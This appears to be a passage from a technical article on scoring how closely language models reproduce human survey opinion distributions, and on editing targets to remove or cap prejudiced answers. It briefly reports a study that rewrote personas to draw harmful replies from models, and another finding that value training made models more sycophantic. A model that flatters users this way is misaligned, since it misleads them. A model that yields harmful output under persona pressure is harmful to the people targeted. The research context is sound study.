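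Neither ranking shows how the models of late 2026 would do. Meister and colleagues' ranking stops at GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and SimBench's stops at models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. *BehaviorBench* offers some evidence of progress since then. When stating percentages, Claude Opus 5 came closer to people than Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly every distance the paper reports. These are Wasserstein distances on other tasks, so they can't be converted into a SimBench score.

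### How close people come to each other

Because of sampling error, a perfect match with a survey is usually out of reach. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) builds this into its scale:

S = 100 (D_reference − D_model)/(D_reference − D_human)

D_model is the model's distance from the human results, D_reference is the distance of an uninformed guess, and D_human is the typical distance of another human sample of the same size. The paper uses the Wasserstein distance, but the formula works equally well with TV. A model that scores 100 is about as close to the human results as a repeat of the experiment would be.

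On this scale, a perfect model, which gives the true population shares, scores more than 100 because it has no sampling error of its own. In the neighbour poll with 100 respondents, the perfect model has an expected TV of 0.050 from the poll, while a second sample of 100 has an expected TV of 0.071. Equal shares have a TV of about 0.267, so the perfect model scores about 111.

*CogGym* (2026), which compares people and models on a wide range of cognitive tasks, reports human and random reference points alongside its scores instead of rescaling the scores. On text tasks, the normalised divergence from human answers was 0.05 for the human reference, 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.28 for random answers. On image tasks, the figures were 0.07, 0.17 and 0.26. The model therefore covered 78% of the distance from random to human on text tasks and 47% on image tasks, a difference that would be hard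 to see from 0.10 and 0.17 alone.

Papers use "human" reference points for very different comparisons, so it is important to check what each one compares. A second sample of 100 people is usually far closer to the first than a single respondent is to the population. If a small panel labels each item, the TV between panel members will be large because each member gives only one answer, and a model with a lower TV may still match the population poorly.

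As another reference, Meister and colleagues asked people to do the same task as the models, estimating how a group would answer. On OpinionQA and the book questions, people had a mean TV of 0.250 and GPT-4 had 0.204. Beating people at this task is a modest achievement, because people are known to be poor judges of what the other political party thinks and, as Meister and colleagues point out, nobody would replace a survey with participants' guesses about each other.

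A human reference is especially useful when the labels are uncertain. Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, had people and models label statements by the kind of solidarity or hostility expressed towards migrants. The score was macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every label equally and has a maximum of 1. On a test set of older speeches, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored only 0.31 with the detailed labels, but human annotators scored 0.30 when each was compared with the consensus of the others.

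Although the models reached the human level, their errors were systematic, so their raw labels overstated one kind of solidarity in the historical trends. Kostikova and colleagues had to correct the trends using a smaller set of human labels. Classifiers that sort texts by opinion carry the same risk.

### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

Even when two papers use the same measure and elicitation method, the number of options affects the score. If everyone in a population gives the same answer, a model that assigns equal shares to all options has a TV of 0.5 on a two-option question and 0.8 on a five-option one. Merging options can hide an error completely. Suppose people's shares on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" are (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1), and the model's are (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3). TV is 0.4. If the researcher merges the two "agree"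 options and the two "disagree" options, both distributions become (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and TV is zero.

An average of one measure also usually can't be converted into an average of another. Squaring a single JS distance gives the JSD, but squaring an average distance gives only a lower bound on the average JSD. *Modular Pluralism*'s best average distance on GlobalOpinionQA, 0.274, could correspond to a mean TV from 0.075 to 0.39, depending on the logarithm base and how the errors are spread over the questions. Claude 3 Opus's mean TV of 0.241 on Meister and colleagues' selection from the same dataset falls within that range, so it is unclear from these results which system matched human opinion more closely. The questions and elicitation methods also differed.

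A score is much easier to interpret if the paper gives:

- the formula, including any square root and the logarithm base
- how the researchers obtained the model's shares, with the number of samples
- how they handled refusals and probability outside the listed options
- the order in which they averaged and rescaled
- the scores of equal shares and of a second human sample on the same questions
- the model version and the date of the test

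Publishing both sets of shares for every question would be better still, because other researchers could then compute whichever measure they need.

### Why researchers prefer bounded scores

The most common reason for avoiding KL is that it can be infinite. Meister and colleagues give an example in which people's shares are (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) and the model's are (0.6, 0.4, 0). Forward KL is infinite, while TV is 0.05, which they say reflects that the distributions are very similar. Such zeros can also occur when models state percentages. SimBench requires whole percentages, so a model has to report a share of 0.4% as 0 or 1.

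This example is a good argument against KL as a score, but not for TV over the JSD, which is also finite here (0.026 in base 2).

A few questions that the model gets badly wrong are also less likely to dominate an average of TV or JS distance. Suppose a benchmark has 99 yes-or-no questions on which people split evenly and the model is off by 15 percentage points. The hundredth is the democracy question asked of Russians, 83.08% of whom chose a strong economy, compared with the model's 1.35%. That question accounts for 40% of the total forward KL, 27% of the total JSD, 6% of the total JS distance and 5% of the total TV. The JSD has a maximum, but that isn't enough to make its average stable. TV and the JS distance are more stable because they grow roughly in proportion to an error, while the JSD and KL grow roughly with its square when the error is small.

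TV is also the easiest to interpret. Hu and colleagues considered the JSD, which is also symmetric and bounded, but chose TV because it directly shows the largest possible error in the model's probabilities. The JS distance has no comparably simple interpretation.

The choice between TV and the JSD often makes little difference to how models rank. Hu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between the two and conclude that the rankings are consistent. The rankings mostly agree for the eight models for which they give both scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is first on both, and Llama 3.1 405B is last. But GPT-4.1 is third by TV, at 0.209, and fifth by the JSD, at 0.070, behind two DeepSeek models that both score 0.069. A difference that small is not a good reason to choose one model over another.

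## What a good average score can hide

A low mean TV or JSD does not show where the remaining error is. It may all be on one rare answer, or two groups may have opposite errors that cancel in the average.

### Lost answers

Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a subgroup that splits (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) among three answers and a model that predicts (0.7, 0.3, 0). TV is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the third answer, which one in ten members chose. A model that predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has the same TV but still gives all three answers.

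The JSD does distinguish the two models, at 0.057 and 0.015 in base 2, but 0.057 still looks like a good score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the top model in the SimBench ranking, had a mean JSD of 0.057 (logarithm base not stated) and a mean TV of 0.191. A model that lost a tenth of opinion in this way on every question would have a mean JSD at least as good as Claude's and about half its mean TV.

In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) measured how often no one in a simulated survey panel chooses an available answer. He built panels of up to 500 simulated respondents, each a language model prompted with four demographic attributes, and gave them questions on which people can tick several options. The study used three surveys and up to five models per survey. In 66 of the 128 combinations of a model and an option, no simulated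 respondent ticked the option. Among the American respondents, 22.1% had visited an emergency room, but two of five models' panels included nobody who had. In Germany, 23% of people named immigration as a main issue, but nobody did in two of three models' panels.

Doudkin's score is the average error per option, so it barely rises when a panel leaves out a rare option. No model's panel included anyone who had recently married, had a child or been the victim of a crime. These three gaps together add only 0.8 percentage points to average errors of about 9 to 12 points.

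Some options may be missing by chance. The 500 respondents shared only 57 to 120 distinct prompts, and repeated prompts tend to produce the same answer. No options were missing when Doudkin asked for the probability of each option instead, but this is nearly guaranteed, because an option's average probability is zero only if every probability in the average is zero.

### Rare answers given too often

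*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, the security study mentioned earlier, gives the clearest published example of the opposite error. Its models looked close to 20 practitioners by 1 − JSD but much further away by 1/(1 + χ²). The study ran GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Gemini Flash and two small Llama models ten times each. Each model's runs gave nearly identical distributions, so random variation between runs does not explain its distance from the practitioners.

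Chi-squared is good at exposing this error, but it is fragile in a survey of 20 people. Suppose a model's shares are (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), and 40% of people choose the second option. The scores depend heavily on how many of the 20 choose the third:

| People choosing the third option | 1 − JSD (base 2) | 1/(1 + χ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A single respondent can move the chi-squared score from 0 to 0.68. The study's low scores are therefore a reason to look at the rare options, but a poor estimate of how much the models overproduce them.

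The researchers also compared the models with annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025, and 1 − JSD was low in every year, so JSD does not always make a model look good.

### Groups whose errors cancel

In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, a population consists of two equal groups. In one group, 80% choose option A, and in the other, 20% do. The model predicts the reverse, 20% and 80%. Both the population and the model's predictions split evenly overall, so the aggregate TV is zero, but the TV within each group is 0.6.

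That example is hypothetical, but a milder version probably occurs in practice. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three base models and their instruction-tuned versions write interview answers to 59 Pew questions about the economy, then used another model to sort the answers into the survey's options. The instruction-tuned models made the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, about twice as large as they are among people. The base models shrank them to about 70% of their size among people. Both figures are somewhat uncertain because the sorting was imperfect (its agreement with an expert, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66).

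A model can double the difference between two groups without changing the aggregate. If 40% of one group and 60% of an equally large group say yes, a model that doubles the gap predicts 30% and 70%. The aggregate is 50% in both cases, so the aggregate TV is zero, but the model is ten points off in each group.

Scoring each group separately and then averaging prevents opposite errors in different groups from canceling out. The average can still hide a poor score for one group, especially if large groups get more weight. Equal weights give small groups more influence, and a worst-group score shows the largest failure. Wu and Bodhwani argue that the choice of summary should depend on what the evaluator wants to claim.

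### Countries that become too similar or too different

A model can also be fairly close to every country and still lose most of what distinguishes them. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure this by comparing each country with the average of all the countries:

CD = average over countries and questions of JSD(p_c, p̄)

CDP = CD of the model / CD of people

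Here p_c is a country's distribution and p̄ is the unweighted average of the countries' distributions. A CDP of 100% means the model's country distributions differ from each other as much as the real ones do. A lower value means the model understates the differences, and a higher value means it exaggerates them.

Chae and colleagues tested how flattening affects the usual score by replacing every country's real distribution with the average, which removes all national differences. The mean base-2 JSD from the real answers was only 0.022 on six World Values Survey questions in six countries, and 0.0047 on 50 personality questions in three countries. Actual model simulations had median JSDs of 0.235 and 0.204, respectively. Erasing every difference between countries therefore produces an error only 9.3% as large as a typical model's on the first survey and 2.3% as large on the second.

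They then tested three ways of prompting four models to answer as people from each country. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the World Values Survey:

| Prompt | Mean JSD (base 2) | CDP |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439% |
| Short persona expanded into a profile | 0.123 | 61% |
| Detailed persona with fixed types of attributes | 0.085 | 27% |

The detailed personas had the lowest JSD in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, but in all eight they shrank the differences between countries the most, to between 14% and 59% of those in the human data. Ranking prompts by JSD would therefore usually favor the one that loses the most national variation. This loss may be partly because the prompt drew attributes such as religion and income without regard to the country.

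Sampling error probably makes some of these CDP scores too high. Each country had 300 simulated respondents, and independent samples of that size would differ even if the underlying distributions were identical. On the personality questions, these chance differences alone would produce a CDP of about 34% if the model used all five options. Three of the four models scored 31% to 35% on those questions with detailed personas, so they may have kept almost no real differences between countries.

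CDP should not replace the JSD, because it measures only the size of the differences between countries. If a model swapped two countries' answers, CDP would stay at 100%. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not remove the flattening, and their models' answers still varied less between countries than people's did.

### The order of the answers

TV and JSD treat answers as unordered labels. Suppose people split (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1) on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One model moves ten percentage points from "agree" to "strongly agree", and another moves the same amount from "agree" to "strongly disagree". Both have a TV of 0.1 and a JSD of 0.020 in base 2. The normalised Wasserstein distance is 0.025 for the first model, which only misreports how strongly some people agree, and 0.075 for the second, which reports them as disagreeing.

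This can determine whether a model seems to know anything at all. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared their models with a guess that gives every option the same share:

| | Mean TV | Mean Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, base model | 0.274 | 0.443 |
| Equal shares | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The model is no better than the guess by TV but clearly better by Wasserstein distance. Across three base models and seven populations, the models beat equal shares in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance but only 11 of 21 by TV. Their answers were often close to the right option but did not match it.

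The ranking of methods can also change with the measure. With Llama 2 13B on the World Values Survey, Chae and colleagues' detailed personas scored better than the short ones on Wasserstein distance (0.668 against 0.780) but worse on JSD (0.224 against 0.189). Which of Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models was best also depended on the measure.

The Wasserstein distance has weaknesses too. If half of people strongly agree and half strongly disagree, a model that always gives the neutral answer has a distance of 0.5, and so does a model that always strongly agrees. TV is 1 for the first model, because nobody chose the neutral answer, and 0.5 for the second. The Wasserstein distance also needs a position for every option, and "don't know" has no natural position.

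*Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) uses the JS distance for unordered categories and the Wasserstein distance where the size of a shift matters. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the two with equal weight. Reporting both distances is more informative than averaging them, because the average doesn't show which kind of error a model makes.

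### A better average with more harmful answers

At worst, a headline metric gives the more harmful model the better score. Suppose ten of a benchmark's 100 questions include an answer that expresses open prejudice.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary yes-or-no questions | 50 / 50 | 60 / 40 | 65 / 35 |
| 10 questions whose last option is harmful | 49 / 49 / 2 | 45 / 45 / 10 | 64 / 34 / 2 |

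Model A gives the prejudiced answer five times as often as people do. Model B gives it at exactly the human rate but is less accurate about ordinary disagreements. Averaged over all 100 questions, the scores are:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.098 | 0.150 |
| JSD (base 2) | 0.0088 | 0.0167 |
| Forward KL | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| Chi-squared | 0.069 | 0.090 |

Model A scores best on every measure, including chi-squared, which penalises errors on rare answers most heavily. Changing the measure does not help here because the 90 ordinary questions dominate the average.

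The choice of measure matters again when the evaluator scores the ten sensitive questions separately. Model B then has the lower JSD, 0.0170 against 0.0222, but model A still has the lower TV, 0.08 against 0.15. Model A could even give the prejudiced answer half the time on those ten questions and still have the lower mean TV over the whole benchmark, at 0.138, although model B would then have the lower mean JSD.

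### Combinations of answers that nobody gives

All the scores so far are computed on one question at a time. Suppose half of a population says yes to two questions and the other half says no to both. A model that answers each question by an independent coin flip has a TV of zero on both, yet half of its simulated respondents say yes to one question and no to the other, which no one in the population does.

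Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested six models for this problem on 100 questions from each of two American surveys. For each real respondent, they measured the distance across all answers to the most similar simulated respondent. They took the 95th percentile of these distances and divided it by the same percentile for real respondents compared with each other. A ratio of 1 means the simulated respondents are about as close to the real ones as another human sample would be.

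| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's shares corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Independent draws from the human shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model with correlations between questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Correcting the shares on every question helped, but it did not make the respondents realistic. The last two rows have an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were trying to match. Even so, they show that a good TV on every question is weak evidence that a simulated population contains believable people.

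Doudkin reached a similar conclusion by asking a model directly for the population's percentages instead of simulating respondents. The average error was 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for panels of simulated respondents, and the direct question was more accurate in all nine comparisons. Because a model can produce accurate percentages without simulating individuals, they are weak evidence that a simulation of individuals works. This matters for someone simulating a survey, but much less for a developer who only wants a model to answer each question in the right proportions.

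### The case for a single bounded score

A benchmark still needs a way to compare models, and a bounded score is at least always finite. If developers chose their own diagnostics for each paper, they could emphasise the ones that made their models look best. Fixing the main metric in advance makes that harder.

Data on rare answers are also limited. For most of SimBench's datasets, Hu and colleagues required at least 100 or 300 people per group, but for two of them the minimum was ten. If 2% of people give an answer, it will appear about twice in a group of 100 and usually not at all in a group of ten. Hu and colleagues left out groups defined by several characteristics, such as women aged 30 to 49, because the samples would be too small. A separate tail score for every question and group would often be mostly noise, whereas mean TV is averaged over thousands of questions.

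This is a good reason to use TV as the main metric, but a much weaker reason to report nothing else, because an evaluator can pool the rare answers over many questions or collect more data on the few questions where harm is likely.

### Additional checks and the samples they need

Wu and Bodhwani recommend publishing an overall score together with checks for missing answers and for the minority tail, broken down by group and with uncertainty intervals. They also suggest log loss (the cross-entropy on individual answers) and the Brier score when suitable human data exist.

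**Missing answers.** Doudkin counts the options that no simulated respondent chose and adds up the human shares of those options. If each person gave one answer, this total is the share of people whose answer the model never gave. The result depends on how many answers the evaluator draws from the model. For a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives 10% of the time, the evaluator needs 29 draws. The number rises to 149 for an answer given 2% of the time and 299 for one given 1% of the time. If the evaluator reads the model's probabilities instead, no option has a probability of exactly zero, so the evaluator needs a threshold below which an option counts as missing, such as a tenth of its human share.

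The tail ratio d/e compares the model's rate of harmful answers with the population's. Its precision depends mainly on how many people in the sample gave those answers. The next table assumes that the sample's rate and the model's rate are both 2%, and that the evaluator can read the model's rate exactly from its probabilities.

| Respondents | People giving the harmful answer | Approximate 95% interval for the ratio |
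|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 0.45 to 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.65 to 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.82 to 1.2 |

If 2% of people give an answer, an evaluator needs about 800 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting that a model gives it twice as often. Pooling several questions helps, but less than the number of answers suggests, because the same few people may give the harmful answer each time. The evaluator should therefore compute the confidence interval by resampling whole respondents, which keeps each person's answers together.

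**Worst-group scores.** The highest of many noisy scores is usually high by chance. Suppose a perfect model predicts the answers to an evenly split yes-or-no question for 20 groups of 100 people. The average TV is about 0.04, but the worst group's is typically about 0.11. With 1,000 people per group, the figures fall to about 0.013 and 0.034. A worst-group score is hard to interpret without the group sizes and the score that a perfect model would get.

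Log loss is more useful than TV in small groups because sampling error does not push its average upwards. It also penalises a model for either overestimating or underestimating an answer's share. If 2% of people give an answer, the average difference in log loss between a model that gives it 2% of the time and one that gives it 10% of the time reaches twice its standard error with about 80 respondents. If the second model instead gives the answer 0.01% of the time, this takes about 290 respondents, because the evidence comes almost entirely from the few people who chose it. If a model assigns the answer a share of 0%, a single person choosing it makes the model's log loss infinite.

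The Brier score is a poor check on whether a model overstates rare, harmful answers. Suppose 2% of a population gives a harmful answer and the rest split evenly between two popular answers. If a model predicts 10% for the harmful answer, taking the extra eight percentage points equally from the popular ones, its expected Brier score rises by 0.0096. If it instead moves eight points from one popular answer to the other, the score rises by 0.0128. The Brier score therefore penalises the harmless error more than the excess prejudice.

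## Removing or capping harmful answers

No divergence distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones, so people have to label the harmful ones first. The developer can then delete them from the target, cap how often the model gives them, or penalise the model more for giving them too often than too rarely.

### Deleting the answers from the target

Suppose harmful answers make up a share e of the survey responses. The developer sets their shares to zero and divides every other share by 1 − e. In the neighbour poll, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.667, 0.333, 0). The harmful answers lose a total of e and the others gain a total of e, so the TV between the survey and the edited target is e.

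Go and colleagues build the same kind of target for outright bans, such as one on curse words. The target has the lowest KL divergence to the original of all distributions that exclude the banned content. Rejection sampling produces it without further training, by drawing an answer from a model that matches the survey and drawing again whenever the answer is harmful.

Now suppose a model trained on the edited target still gives harmful answers with probability d, and keeps the others in the right proportions. Each harmless answer then has 1 − d times its target share, and the measures become:

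TV = d

Forward KL = −ln(1 − d) ≈ d

JSD = H(d/2) − ½H(d) ≈ (d/2) ln 2, which is d/2 in base 2

Reverse KL = ∞

Harmful answers have a target probability of zero, so they add nothing directly to forward KL, which rises only because the model gives the harmless answers slightly too little probability. If the model gives harmful answers probability d > 0, their probability in the JSD's midpoint distribution is d/2. They therefore contribute ½ d ln 2 to the JSD, and the remaining terms nearly cancel. Reverse KL is infinite because it contains the term d ln(d/0).

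| Model's rate of harmful answers | TV | JSD (base 2) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | infinite |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.0101 | 0.0202 | infinite |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.0519 | 0.1054 | infinite |

When a model left out a 2% tail that was in the unedited target, forward KL was infinite and reverse KL was only 0.0202. If the tail is deleted from the target instead and the model keeps it, the two KL values swap, but TV and the JSD don't change.

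Forward KL is therefore a mild way to enforce a ban. Its gradient on a harmful answer's logit equals the model's share for that answer, so it shrinks as the answer gets rarer. On a two-option question with a learning rate of 1, cutting the harmful answer's share from 10% to 1% takes about 45 steps, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% takes about 450 more. TV is about as fast, and the JSD takes roughly three times as long. Reverse KL can't be used unless the developer leaves a little probability on the harmful answers in the target. With 0.1% left there, a model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time has a reverse KL of 0.041 and a forward KL of 0.016.

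Rescaling assumes that the people who gave the deleted answers would otherwise have answered like everyone else, which may be wrong. Someone who minds having a neighbour of another religion might say they have no view rather than say they don't mind, in which case (0.6, 0.4, 0) would be a better edited target. Deletion also affects groups unequally. If 2% of one group and 20% of another give harmful answers, their targets move by 0.02 and 0.20 in total variation, and some of the real difference between the groups disappears.

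### Putting a ceiling on the harmful share

A ceiling keeps the survey as the target and limits how often the model may give the labelled answers. If T is the set of harmful answers and c the ceiling, the problem is to

minimise D(p, q) subject to Σ_{i in T} q_i ≤ c

The standard method adds the limit to the loss with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

D(p, q) + λ (Σ_{i in T} q_i − c)

The multiplier is the rate at which the mismatch would fall if the developer raised the ceiling c slightly. It is zero if the best-fitting model is already below the ceiling.

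Suppose people's shares are (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), the last answer is harmful, and the ceiling is 1%. Under forward KL, setting the derivative for each share to zero gives

p_i/q_i = μ for harmless answers, and p_i/q_i = μ + λ for harmful ones

where μ is a second multiplier that makes the shares sum to one. All harmless answers have the same ratio, so they keep their proportions. They share 0.99 instead of 0.95, which gives (0.625, 0.365, 0.010). The ratio is 0.96 for the harmless answers and 5 for the harmful one, so λ is 4.04. Raising the ceiling by a tenth of a percentage point would lower forward KL by about 0.004.

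Under TV, the lowest possible mismatch is 0.04, because four percentage points have to leave the harmful answer. TV does not settle where they go, as long as no harmless answer falls below its survey share:

| Model's shares | TV | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.625, 0.365, 0.010) | 0.04 | 0.0413 |
| (0.640, 0.350, 0.010) | 0.04 | 0.0417 |
| (0.600, 0.390, 0.010) | 0.04 | 0.0426 |

JSD and reverse KL have the same solution as forward KL because their functions f are strictly convex, whereas TV's f is linear on either side of 1. But forward KL is only slightly lower at this solution than at the other two splits, so a model with other errors to correct could easily end up with one of those.

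TV causes a bigger problem if the developer replaces the ceiling with a fixed penalty of λ per unit of harmful share. Under forward KL, λ = 4.04 gives a harmful share of exactly 1%, but no fixed penalty does this under TV. Removing a point of harmful share raises TV by one point, so the model keeps the full 5% if λ is below 1 and drops to zero if λ is above 1. Penalizing only the share above the ceiling, at a rate higher than 1, solves this.

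The developer also has to decide whether the ceiling applies to each question or to the average across questions. Suppose two questions have harmful tails of 2% and 8%, and their average may not exceed 1%. Minimizing forward KL shrinks both tails by about the same factor, to roughly 0.4% and 1.6%. That split also minimizes TV, but so does keeping the whole 2% tail and removing the 8% tail.

For questions with fixed options, the simplest method is to compute the capped shares in advance and train on them like any other target. Every share is still positive, so even reverse KL stays finite. With cross-entropy on single respondents, the developer can get the same result by weighting each harmful answer by 0.192 and every other answer by 1. For free text, the developer can use the same weights to build the target for f-DPG.

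### Charging more for excess than for shortfall

TV counts every error at a rate of ½, whichever direction it goes in. A developer can raise the rate to 2.5 when the model gives a labelled answer too often and leave everything else alone. If 2% of people give the harmful answer and the model's other shares stay in proportion, the scores are:

| Model's rate | TV | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
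| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The asymmetric version distinguishes a model that never expresses the prejudice from one that expresses it twice as often as people do. But the score is no longer symmetric. If 10% of people gave the answer and the model gave it 2% of the time, the score would be 0.08 instead of 0.24. The score is also harder to interpret, because its maximum is now 3 and a score of 0.24 no longer means that 24% of answers would have to change.

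Like the other measures, this penalty is lowest when the model matches the survey shares, including those of harmful answers. The asymmetry therefore matters only when the model has to compromise. If the model cannot tell a set of two-option questions apart, minimizing TV leads it to the median harmful share across those questions, while minimizing this penalty leads it to the lower quartile. Reverse KL is asymmetric in the same direction, but its asymmetry applies to every rare answer, harmful or not.

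### What experiments on safety and pluralism have measured

In the closest experiment to training on survey answers, Choi, Lee and colleagues (*Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, 2025) trained versions of Llama-2 7B to match 154 different sets of values, 140 of which came from respondents to the European Social Survey. They gave the models 3,000 toxic sentence openings to complete and scored the results with an automatic classifier.

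| Training data | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|
| None | 17.0% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 4.9% |
| Dolly (instructions) | 5.9% |
| Grammar correction | 5.2% |
| Dialogue summaries | 17.6% |
| Value profiles (average of 154 models) | 30.9% |

Toxic training text does not explain the increase, since only five of more than 8,000 samples scored above 50% for toxicity and none above 70%. Describing the values in the prompt, without training, left toxicity at 17.7%. However, the training set for the value profiles consisted of arguments about social issues, and none of the comparison datasets contained arguments, so learning to argue may account for part of the effect. Choi and colleagues also used the JSD to pick the 140 respondents for their similarity to 14 artificial extremes, such as caring only about power, so the respondents were not typical.

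Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026), in *When Personas Become Harmful*, measured the trade-off. They paired more than 11,000 controversial topics with personas (short descriptions of a person's values) and had a language model repeatedly rewrite both to get a harmful reply from a target model. This worked for 47% of topics from a debate website and 55% of those from the news. They then trained five open models on rewritten replies that kept the persona's position but removed the harm. Another language model scored harmfulness and faithfulness to the persona from 0 to 1.

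| Model | Harmfulness, before | Harmfulness, after | Faithfulness, before | Faithfulness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.619 | 0.369 | 0.809 | 0.728 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.647 | 0.394 | 0.816 | 0.769 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.574 | 0.251 | 0.789 | 0.671 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.420 | 0.268 | 0.639 | 0.649 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.616 | 0.245 | 0.842 | 0.635 |

Four of the five models became less faithful as they became safer, but Qwen3-8B did not. These are worst cases, because the personas were chosen to provoke harm. In another version, Shen and colleagues gave the model separate settings for safety and adherence to the persona, so users could choose the balance. The correlation between requested and measured safety was 0.64 to 0.68 for four models but only 0.35 for Llama.

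Other results suggest that safety and pluralism can improve together. In Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated replies to prompts about gender. The researchers trained seven models on the toxicity ratings and varied how they handled disagreement between raters:

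| Handling of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating gives the model more training examples, while the last row is based on little data because raters disagreed on 85% of replies. Averaging and majority vote are fairer to compare, because both leave at most one label per reply, and averaging still did clearly better. Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives improves safety, but their raters were judging whether replies were toxic. Those ratings contain the information about harm that opinion shares lack, so the result does not apply to a model trained to repeat a population's opinions.

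The choice of values also affects safety. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026) trained models to express 15 values and found that positive ones increased safety, although all of them made the models more validating and sycophantic. According to the preprint, *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), even positive or neutral values can reduce safety.

None of these experiments trained a model on survey shares and compared the unedited target with one whose harmful answers were deleted or capped. Jo did train on survey shares and looked for side effects. General knowledge got worse on almost all topics, while answers to eight open questions, including one on the death penalty, showed no discernible change. Jo did not test for toxicity or prejudice.

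Such a test would need a control, because any further training can change a model's safety. Training on the Dolly dataset made Llama-2 less toxic in Choi and colleagues' experiment, but *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that it made a Mistral model's replies to harmful requests more toxic. A suitable control would be a model trained on the same questions, with the shares shuffled among the questions. The researchers would also have to repeat the safety tests, since a model can give both safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt.

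### Who decides which answers are harmful

Shen and colleagues took their standard from UNESCO's principles of global citizenship, such as respect for diversity. They acknowledge the objection that these principles carry liberal democratic values that not every culture shares. They reply that 194 member states recognise the principles, and that the principles don't prescribe a position on any contested topic. A written standard is also consistent, and critics can read it. But the principles are general, so whoever applies them must decide most of what counts as harmful. Three people checked a sample of replies that the automatic judge had passed as safe, and they considered 24% of the replies written with a persona to be harmful.

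The alternative is to ask the public. Ali and colleagues argue that developers are too narrow a group to define safety alone. They found that men rated the same replies as 18% less toxic than women did. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 100 ratings for each prompt and found that disagreement about harm depended on how raters' identities and values combined with the kind of harm. A different panel would therefore produce a different list of answers to delete. A vote also gives no special weight to the targets of a prejudice, who are often a minority.

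Using the amount of support to decide which answers to remove or cap would be worse. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some evidence supports it or significant parts of the population agree with it, and they allow further restrictions for safety. Without those restrictions, a prejudice held by 30% of people would count as reasonable, and a small religious minority's belief might not.

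The same difficulty arises in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), which represents public preferences by a weighted set of reward functions, each of which ranks replies from one point of view. The paper proves that a developer can remove extreme outliers with limited effect. Removing outliers with a total weight of w shifts the set's preferences by at most w, much as deleting a tail of size e shifts an opinion target by e. But an outlier is a function that often disagrees with people, whether or not it endorses anything harmful. The guarantee is also weak on contested topics. If even the best function disagrees with 30% of judgements, the theorem allows functions that disagree at least three times as often, with 90% or more of judgements, to make up half the total weight.

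In free text, the developer can sometimes avoid deleting an opinion by labelling how a text expresses it. Shen and colleagues treat opposition to same-sex marriage as a legitimate position and language that demeans gay people as harmful. The developer could cap only the demeaning texts and keep the position at its survey share. A multiple-choice poll does not allow this, because each option is only a position.

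### Describing opinion or editing it

The case against editing is strongest when someone uses the model to learn what people think. A researcher who pilots a questionnaire on religious prejudice needs the model's answers to include the 10% of people who would mind a neighbour of another faith. A model trained on the edited target would predict that nobody minds, and a policymaker who relied on it might conclude that the problem had gone away. Editing also lets a developer make public opinion look more like the developer's own, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

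The case for editing is that a model answering in the first person expresses opinions as well as describing them. If it talks to a million people and matches the neighbour poll, it will express the prejudice to about 100,000 of them, including some who belong to the religion in question. No survey respondent reaches that many people, and matching the poll accurately doesn't make the answer less hurtful to the person who receives it.

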